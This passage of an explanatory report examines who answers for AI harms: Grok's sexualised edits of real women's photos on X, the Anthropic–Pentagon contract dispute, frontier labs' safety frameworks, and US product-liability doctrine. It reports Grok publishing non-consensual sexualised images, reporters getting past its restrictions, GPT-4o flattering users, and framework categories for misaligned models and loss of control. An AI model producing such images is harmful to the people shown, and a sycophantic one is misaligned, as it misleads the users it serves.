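Grok was a harder case because it has many uses and xAI didn't sell it mainly as a tool for undressing people. It is built into the social network X, where anyone could ask it for something by replying to a post. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Users began asking it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok published the results under the original posts, where the women and everyone else could see them.

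The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated from the sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that time (190 a minute), including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers sexualised images in general, so the number of real people depicted without their consent would be lower.

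xAI's rules did not permit pornographic images of real people. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective from January of that year, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" as well as sexualising children. It was less clear about bikinis, since a picture can humiliate someone without being pornographic.

Elon Musk, who controlled both xAI and X, blamed the users. On 3 January 2026 he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He later added that Grok generates images only at users' request, and that the company would fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected.

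Musk was right that people had to ask for these images. The users who did so were wrong, and many meant to humiliate the women in them. But asking a chatbot to change someone's clothes is not hacking, and the editing feature was there to fulfil exactly that sort of request. xAI had also offered a "spicy" mode for sexual material in its image generator since August 2025, so it can't have been surprised that some customers wanted sexual pictures. xAI's own system also made and published the images, whereas a person who uploads a picture to X must already have it.

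On 9 January, the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, and those who still could had to pay. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

The changes were incomplete. That month, after X had announced the new restrictions, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues to Grok and told it that the people in them did not consent. In a first round of tests, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a review dated 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and criticised its age checks and content moderation.

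Regulators treated the company as responsible along with its users. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features.

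The EU has since legislated as well as investigated. Under its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a company that hadn't taken adequate measures against foreseeable images of this kind could not excuse itself by pointing out that users had requested them.

The women in the photographs had a further difficulty, because usage policies are agreements between a company and its customers, and Grok could produce undressed images of women who had never used it. In January 2026, the writer Ashley St Clair sued xAI over images of her. xAI sued her in return, citing the terms that were supposed to protect people like her. It argued that she had accepted them and so should have sued in Texas.

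SpaceXSI now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any alteration that shows a real person in an intimate or sexual context. This closes the gap over bikini images. Whether the rule protects anyone depends on what Grok does when a user ignores it. The consumer terms don't cover Grok on X, where the images had spread, and refer users there to X's terms.

### When the customer is the Defense Department

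Users and deployers who break a policy are usually in a weak position because the developer can close their accounts. In early 2026, however, Anthropic had a customer that could retaliate. The US Defense Department, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of people in the United States and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

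On 27 February the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes. The designation comes from a law on military procurement and can keep a supplier out of defence contracts. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The department denied that its intended use was what Anthropic considered misuse. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the department could carry out.

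This objection has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board, and a commander can't easily plan an operation with a supplier that might decide partway through that its terms forbid it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A company that knows its product is unsuitable for a task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that task. If it sold the product anyway and an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, customer misuse would be a poor excuse.

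Anthropic's restrictions were not a way to shift blame, because the company risked a large contract to keep them enforceable. A company that only wanted protection from liability could have kept the clause, let the department do as it liked and pointed to the clause afterwards. The nudify sites have never taken a comparable risk for their consent clauses.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. It now requires its review and approval for any use in national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Approved partners must still preserve human judgement over the use of force, and OpenAI's principles prohibit mass domestic surveillance. As written, these terms are close to what Anthropic wanted, though their effect depends heavily on who decides whether a programme counts as mass surveillance.

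Anthropic still prohibits weapons design, targeting software and "battlefield management" in its general policy. But it may agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the possible harms. Two organisations could therefore use Claude for the same task, and only the one without such a contract would be misusing it.

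## Which harms AI companies' safety frameworks cover

Usage policies bind a developer's customers, while the developer's rules for itself are mostly in its safety framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work in roughly the same way. Each company picks a few kinds of disaster and sets a capability threshold for each, which describes the ability a model would need to help cause it. The company then tests its models for those abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold or comes close.

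### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while developing a Critical model, and it promises to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

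These thresholds can delay a company's work and require more computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI took these steps partly in response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

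Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for some harms that are significant but less than severe. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring, verifying users and closing accounts.

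Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth concerns AI that automates or greatly accelerates research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and security against model theft.

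Anthropic's thresholds bind it less than they used to. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but crossing a threshold no longer automatically requires Anthropic to pause.

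### Hostile users and misaligned models

OpenAI considers separate safeguards for two main routes to severe harm: a malicious user who exploits the model, and a misaligned model that causes the harm on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes both in a heading about protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale". The table sorts each company's categories by what has to go wrong for the harm to occur.

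| Company | A hostile person | A misaligned model | Either, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | No tracked category of its own | Cyberattacks (either); AI self-improvement (neither) |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness | Accelerated or automated AI research |
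| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research |

The last column shows that these frameworks cover some harms that don't require a bad actor. OpenAI worries that self-improving AI could create new risks faster than people can identify and address them, which could happen even if everyone meant well and every model followed its instructions. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" from automated AI research for a similar reason.

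Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also unusual because the person misusing the model might work for the developer. At that level, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include restricting what a company's own staff can do with its models, "up to and including the company's CEO".

The companies design their tests with deliberate attackers in mind. To measure what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. This makes sense for weapons, since the attacker will try everything. OpenAI would learn very little from such a test about the man with the companion app, who isn't trying to extract anything. The harm to him depends on how the ordinary product behaves over several months.

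### Persuasion under three headings

Persuasion is a useful test because a model can change people's minds with or without a hostile user. A propagandist might use a chatbot to spread lies about an election. A chatbot might also talk someone out of a sensible decision, without anyone intending it, because its training rewarded agreement.

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking in its safety framework until April 2025. It stopped because, it said, persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, which require a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political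 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

One critic told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, noting that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon.

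The researcher is right that testing is difficult, but terms of service only cover persuasion that a customer asks for. Ten days after OpenAI published the revised framework, it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, who had not violated the terms by being flattered. Keeping the old category might not have helped, because it covered a model's power to change people's beliefs, and GPT-4o's flattery mostly affirmed beliefs they already held.

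OpenAI's framework also has "Research Categories" for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve more work. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Persuasion was also hard to measure, but OpenAI moved it out of the framework.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a critical level for "harmful manipulation" and classified it as misuse. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which concerns manipulative capabilities "that could be misused" to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

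The threshold is broader than its heading because it doesn't mention a user's intentions. In version 3.1, a model reaches it if its manipulative capabilities are enough to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in those contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. A health chatbot that had learned to agree with everyone, and so encouraged thousands of people to stop taking their medicine, could arguably qualify. Google DeepMind would then follow its process for misuse. Several of the safeguards suggested there, such as user verification and closing accounts, wouldn't help these patients, though more safety training, which is also on the list, might.

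The company's research already covers more than misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method for testing manipulation on human participants. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model steered explicitly or less explicitly, and then measure attitudes and behaviour again. They record how well manipulation works ("efficacy") and how prone the model is to attempt it ("propensity"). Propensity matters even when nobody wants to manipulate anyone, but the company still describes the purpose of this work as making sure AI "can't be misused".

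Google DeepMind kept manipulation under misuse in version 3.1 of its framework and still calls the threshold exploratory. The new tracked levels, which are for harm that is less than severe, cover weapons and misalignment but not manipulation, although the company may add more. It is also unclear how the company chose its categories. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that the framework attributed the choice to "early research" and described no formal method. The current version uses the same phrase.

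Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability not yet understood well enough to include. The four thresholds in version 3.4 still don't cover persuasion.

Within about a year and a half, one company removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't meet the company's criteria, another added it as a kind of misuse, and a third left it out because it wasn't well enough understood. All three could have been looking at the same evidence, and the differences seem to come largely from what each company thinks a framework is for.

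### What the law requires companies to consider

OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its four risk categories are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

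These are the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. "Strategic" suggests a plan, so the description poorly fits an app that is designed to lengthen sessions and makes people dependent as a side effect.

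The code lets companies consider more than four risks, though. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template framework based on the code. The template counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably do widespread damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. The code's appendix lists public mental health and economic security among the things developers should consider when they look for further risks. A developer could therefore assess widespread dependence under the code's existing wording. It is less clear whether any developer must do so, because the developer first decides whether the risk is systemic.

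OpenAI includes manipulation in its governance framework but sets no real threshold for it. The other three categories have tiers with descriptions and examples, and OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for them. In a paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

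Anthropic seems to have made a similar addition. When it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it also listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic keeps this framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it regards as its own view of best practice.

California's law is narrower. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control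 of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

These thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are far lower than OpenAI's "thousands" of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. But lowering them further would not cover the companion app. If 5,000 people were each badly harmed by months of dependence, that would be 5,000 incidents rather than one, and none would be of a kind on California's list, which also omits manipulation.

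### Where companies deal with the harms of ordinary use

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for emotional dependence, sycophancy or job losses. All of these can result from a product that does what its customers want. A company that replaces its translators with a language model isn't misusing it, and the model isn't misaligned if it translates well.

The companies address these problems in other documents. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic, and an October 2025 revision added a section on respecting people's ties to others, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants, says Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. These documents place responsibility sensibly,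 because they describe what the model should do rather than what the user may ask.

A behaviour specification needs tests. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies. In the same work, clinicians who judged whether the model's answers were appropriate agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A company can't expect an automated grader to settle questions on which experts disagree this often, but the grader can still catch answers that nearly all of them would reject.

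After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, and to adding sycophancy tests to its reviews. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a threshold for harm from ordinary use, although it didn't publish a score that would stop a launch.

Anthropic's system cards for new models report tests for sycophancy and of how Claude responds to people who may be suicidal. For harms outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. It also mentions research on the emotional impacts of AI, and an Economic Index that uses millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use Claude at work. The index can show which tasks people hand over to Claude but not who lost a job as a result, and no finding would oblige Anthropic to change a product.

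Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's wider responsibility and safety practices, which cover other risks. It doesn't specify which of those practices would apply to a user who had become dependent on Gemini.

### Harms that are small for each person

The companies respond to complaints about these gaps by saying that the frameworks are meant only for the most severe risks. OpenAI sets a high bar so that such risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and says its safety work also covers many lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to organise a company, because people responsible for preventing a pandemic would probably do that job worse if they also had to discuss whether ChatGPT flatters its users too much.

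The reply works less well if "lesser" refers to the total harm, because a harm can be very small for each person and still pass the test of size. Suppose that a chatbot with a billion users raised each user's risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000 a year. That would be roughly a tenth of the world's average rate, and far too small an increase to notice in any one person or in a test with a thousand people. But it would mean 10,000 additional deaths a year, which is well within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. There is no good evidence that any chatbot has this effect, and chatbots may prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

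OpenAI's other criteria for tracking a risk are more likely to exclude this one. The chatbot's effect would be plausible but very hard to measure. It might not be "net new", since people could already become dependent on social media in 2021. The requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy is hard to apply here. Nobody can remedy a death, but the company could change the product before most of the deaths happened.

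That possibility is the best argument for treating slow harms differently. After someone releases a virus, it may be too late to do anything, whereas OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. A capability threshold may also be the wrong tool for dependence. A fairly weak model can make people dependent if it is patient and always available, so testing only the most capable models would miss many of the products that could do this. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release seems right for these harms.

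But a slow harm gives a company time to act only if the company is looking for it and has some idea of how much is too much. GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous, and users complained within days. A gradual increase in loneliness would produce no such complaints, and the people affected might like the product more than anyone. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation even though the company notes the "lower velocity" of the harm, which it treats only as a reason against very costly security.

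OpenAI could base such a threshold on its existing estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment. It could decide in advance that if an update doubled that share in a trial, it would hold the update back until it understood why. The measure is imprecise, so the company would have to use the same method before and after the update. Some of the attachment might be harmless, but a delay of a few weeks to find out would be a much smaller burden than the safeguards for Astra.

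## How liability law treats intended use and foreseeable misuse

Someone whose injury falls outside a developer's safety framework can still sue the developer. In the United States the claim would usually rest on product liability law, which varies from state to state and developed around cases involving cars, machinery and chemicals. Courts in those cases mostly decided that a manufacturer could not limit its responsibility by defining what its product was for.

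### Two tests for a defective design

A kettle with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, because it doesn't match the manufacturer's design. In a design defect case, every kettle may match the design, and the injured person argues that the design itself should have been safer. "It worked as designed" is therefore no defence to such a claim.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, allows the injured person to use either of two tests. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction, sets out one of them, the consumer expectations test. Jurors decide whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". The test therefore covers injuries from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen.

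The ordinary consumer in this test is a hypothetical reasonable person, so the plaintiff's own expectations don't count. Lawyers usually can't call experts to testify about what consumers expect, because jurors are supposed to know. The test therefore works only where everyday experience gives people some minimum idea of how safe the product should be. This can be true even of a complicated product like a car, since people expect a parked car not to catch fire even if they don't understand its fuel system.

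A California appeals court refused to apply the test in a 2026 case against Tesla. According to Notice Registry, a service that tracks court filings, the case involved a toddler's uncommon misuse of a car with complex systems specific to Tesla. The court held that ordinary consumers lack the experience to form safety expectations about such an incident. The plaintiff had given up the other test, so she lost.

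Chatbots could fall on either side of this line. Most people probably expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to hurt himself, but it is much harder to say what they expect a companion app to do to somebody who talks to it every evening for six months. The man in the invented example would therefore be wise to use the second test as well.

That test, which lawyers often call the risk-utility test, weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under the jury instruction reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the potential harm, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove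 that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Some invented figures illustrate how the test might apply to the companion app. Suppose that one user in 1,000 becomes so dependent that he suffers $50,000 of harm, an average of $50 per user. If the company could prevent half of these cases by no longer rewarding the app for longer conversations, the change would prevent an average of $25 of harm per user. The existing design would look hard to justify if the change cost less than that, including the value of any enjoyment other users lost. Jurors don't have to do this calculation, and nobody has reliable figures for it. But a jury might well be unimpressed by a company's objection to the cost of the safer design if most of that cost was lost revenue from dependent customers.

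### Cars that are not made for crashing

Both tests cover foreseeable use, but American courts first had to give up an older rule. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered the death of Roy Evans. Another car had hit his Chevrolet station wagon from the left as it crossed an intersection, and the side collapsed onto him. His widow argued that General Motors should have fitted side rails to the car's X-shaped frame. The company conceded that its cars must be reasonably fit for their purpose but denied that crashing was part of that purpose.

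The court agreed with General Motors by two votes to one. It held that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even though the manufacturer can foresee them. It accepted the company's comparison with driving into lakes, which General Motors also knew people sometimes did, though nobody thought it had to equip its cars with pontoons.

Judge Kiley dissented, citing more than 45,000 traffic deaths a year. He would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable protection against accidents that they can foresee and that buyers can't avoid "despite careful use".

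Two years later, another federal appeal court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected the same defence in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. He argued that the car's design had made his injuries worse, though it hadn't caused the crash. The court called the company's reading of "intended use" "much too narrow and unrealistic", because cars are meant to be driven on roads, where there is always some risk of a collision. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills somebody. A manufacturer that knows this can't escape responsibility by saying it doesn't intend its cars to crash.

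The court agreed with General Motors about the lakes, but it required carmakers to take reasonable care to avoid exposing people to unreasonable risk in a collision. That duty didn't extend to making a car crash-proof. The court sent the case back to the lower court, where the company could still show that its steering assembly was reasonable.

In *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit also went further than Kiley, who wanted to protect careful drivers. It described collisions as foreseeable "with or without fault of the user", so a driver's carelessness doesn't by itself end the manufacturer's duty.

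For some years courts had to choose between *Larsen* and *Evans*. When the question first came up in Nebraska, in *Friedrich v. Anderson*, the plaintiff relied on *Larsen* and the defendants on *Evans*. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976), the Southern District of Indiana still set out the *Evans* rule in the case of a truck driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured in a crash. His widow appealed, and in November 1977 the Seventh Circuit overruled its own *Evans* decision.

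The change replaced the manufacturer's stated purpose with foreseeability. A company can still influence which uses are foreseeable, since people are more likely to use a product as its advertisements suggest. But if it knows that people also use the product in other ways, leaving those uses out of the manual doesn't make them unforeseeable. A company that adds a "for entertainment only" clause to its companion app is similarly trying to exclude the harmful use from the product's stated purpose.

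The same reasoning weakens a defence that users broke the rules. One of the older cases the Eighth Circuit reviewed concerned a General Motors ignition that let drivers remove the key while the engine was running. Texas law forbade leaving a car unattended with its engine on, and the Texas court wouldn't presume that the company should have expected people to break that law. A developer that declines to plan for users who break its terms is making much the same argument, which is reasonable if almost everyone follows the rule but not if thousands of people break it every week.

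Foreseeability alone doesn't determine liability. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, decided in 1967, the plaintiff objected to the speed and power of a car whose driver had hit him. The court found no duty to hide the car's reserve power in advertising "to avoid possible misuse of that power by a wantonly negligent driver". It relied partly on *Evans*, but the result might be the same today. Even though speeding is foreseeable, a jury could find a fast car reasonable because drivers sometimes need to accelerate. AI developers can similarly argue that although a model able to write persuasive emails will help some fraudsters, making it a bad writer would be a poor remedy.

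### How extraordinary a misuse has to be

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. They aren't binding, but courts often adopt parts of them. The section on defective products in the Second Restatement of Torts (1965) excused the seller when an injury came from abnormal handling or consumption. Its examples included a person who knocks a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off and a child who makes himself ill by eating too much candy.

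The man with the companion app seems similar to that child, since he had far too much of something that does most people no harm. One difference is that the company trained its app to prolong conversations, whereas no confectioner adjusts each sweet to keep a particular child eating.

The Third Restatement on product liability (1998) defines a design defect by the foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. It doesn't require manufacturers to guard against every conceivable abuse, but it treats misuse as relevant to questions such as whether the product was defective, what caused the harm and how to divide the loss. If a warning would leave much of the risk in place, its commentary favours removing the danger by design where that is reasonable. A developer that could retrain its model would therefore find it hard to rely on a warning in small print.

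In California, a company can escape strict product liability completely because of misuse only if it proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm (jury instruction 1245, California Courts). Proving that the user did something foolish, or something the manufacturer forbade, isn't enough.

The notes to the instruction quote earlier decisions that make the defence even harder to establish. The company only had to foresee the risk of harm, not the particular act that led to it. A developer can't predict the exact words a suicidal teenager will type, but it can predict that some of its users will be suicidal teenagers. Foreseeability is also normally for the jury to decide, unless the facts leave no room for reasonable disagreement. In one cited case, the gun maker Glock argued that a man's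 injuries were solely due to his failure to store his pistol safely, and the court refused to decide that without a trial.

The company is still liable if the misuse was only part of the cause, though it may pay less. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, a plaintiff's own negligence reduces the award. Suppose a jury values the companion app user's losses at $1 million and finds him 30% at fault for ignoring repeated reminders to stop. He would receive $700,000. That seems a sensible way to treat a careless user of a badly designed product, and it avoids having to choose between "misuse" and "defect" as the only correct description.

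A separate instruction covers wrongdoing by someone else, such as a scammer who uses a voice-cloning tool to rob a pensioner. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the tool's seller must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find the scammer's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary, that the seller had no reason to expect it, and that the kind of harm differed from what the seller's own conduct could have been expected to cause. The seller would struggle on every point, because fraud is one of the most obvious abuses of voice cloning. It could still win by showing that its design was reasonable.

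Defendants sometimes win with the misuse defence. In *Bjoin v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2025), a man with lung cancer had cut asbestos cement pipe with a power saw in the 1980s. The jury found that his exposure to the company's pipe was a substantial factor in his risk of developing cancer, but also that using a power saw was so extraordinary by then that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. His co-workers remembered people using power saws, but an expert testified that the practice had essentially stopped after 1980 or 1981.

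The appeal court upheld the verdict, largely because the plaintiff's lawyers hadn't set out the evidence against their case as the rules require. The decision is therefore little evidence of how strong the defence was. The court also suggested, without deciding, that a manufacturer might not be liable even for foreseeable misuse if the user already knew the danger.

AI developers may find it harder than pipe manufacturers to argue that they did not foresee how their product would be used. J-M Manufacturing had to learn what happened on building sites from reports and visits, while a company that runs a chatbot has the conversations on its own servers. OpenAI has published figures on some of the riskiest conversations. If courts hold such figures against companies, a company might decide it is safer not to collect them. A court can reduce that incentive by asking what the company should have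 known, which is what "reasonably foreseeable" already means.

### Laws that protect the makers of guns, video recorders and internet services

Lawmakers and courts have sometimes chosen to protect a company when a wrongdoer misuses a product that works properly. The clearest American example is the 2005 firearms statute, reproduced in the United States Code as *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022). In its findings, Congress declared that gun companies should not be liable for harm caused by people who criminally or unlawfully misuse products that "function as designed and intended". The statute bars most such lawsuits from federal and state courts.

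In design defect law, a product that works as designed can still have a defective design, whereas the firearms statute treats working as designed as a reason to block a lawsuit. It makes an exception for design defects in guns used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the statute treats that act as the sole cause of the injury, so a jury never considers whether a different design, such as a lock that recognises the owner, would have prevented the shooting.

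Other exceptions cover sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is likely to use it dangerously, and companies that knowingly break the laws on selling or marketing guns. The statute also defines "unlawful misuse" as conduct that violates a law or regulation on the use of the product, so a manufacturer can't turn a use into misuse by banning it in its terms of service. If Congress copied this definition into a law on AI, a scammer's phishing email would probably count as misuse, but using a companion app for five hours a day would not.

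Congress's reasons for shielding the gun industry from liability don't all apply to AI. It cited the constitutional right to bear arms and the many laws that already regulate guns, and it described the harm as "solely caused by others". That phrase poorly describes the harm when a chatbot flatters a vulnerable person for months. Congress also argued that holding an entire industry responsible for criminals' acts could burden lawful trade, which is a better argument for shielding AI. People who want a liability shield for open models have a fair point here, since a developer can't monitor these models once others have downloaded them.

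Copyright law has its own line of cases on useful tools that people use to infringe. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces it to a 1911 Supreme Court decision about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Court held the film's producer responsible for theatre showings that infringed the rights in the novel, because the company had advertised the film for that use.

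In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers were copying television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Sony only had to show that the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, and recording a programme to watch it later was one. Fred Rogers, who presented a children's show, testified that he was happy for families to record it.

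Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, tried to use the same rule. People used the software mainly to copy music and films illegally, but it also had lawful uses. In 2005 the Supreme Court explained that *Sony* only stops courts from inferring a guilty purpose from the product alone. According to the holding, as reproduced by Open Casebook, a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows this by clear expression or other steps, even if the device also has lawful uses.

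In the latest case, Sony Music and other record companies sued the internet provider Cox Communications for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing copyright, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the decision against Cox, holding that a company is not liable "for merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some will infringe. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a company can now be liable in such cases only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Ochoa writes that for more than 50 years lower courts had also allowed liability when a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Two of the nine justices agreed that Cox should win but would have kept this third basis for liability.

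Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) discusses possible implications for generative AI services. If courts extended the rule in *Cox* to every harm from AI, the nudify sites would still face liability, since they advertised the abuse and built a service for it. The maker of a general image generator would be much safer, because it could keep offering the tool even if it knew that thousands of customers were using it to humiliate real people, provided it hadn't encouraged them.

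There are good reasons not to extend the rule that far. *Cox* was about secondary liability, or responsibility for someone else's wrong, and courts understandably want proof of bad intent before they impose it. A design defect claim is about the manufacturer's own choices. The man with the companion app hasn't wronged anybody, so there is no other wrongdoer whose guilt the company could share. Cox also only carried its customers' data, while an image generator makes the picture itself.

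Internet companies have another protection in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a social media post can generally sue whoever wrote it but not the platform. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself helped to create or develop. A chatbot's developer can argue that the user's prompt and the training data came from others, but the sentences in the reply are new. The law's two original sponsors have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Some courts have also allowed claims about a platform's own design to proceed. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how Section 230 applies to chatbots.

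### Foreseeable misuse in European law

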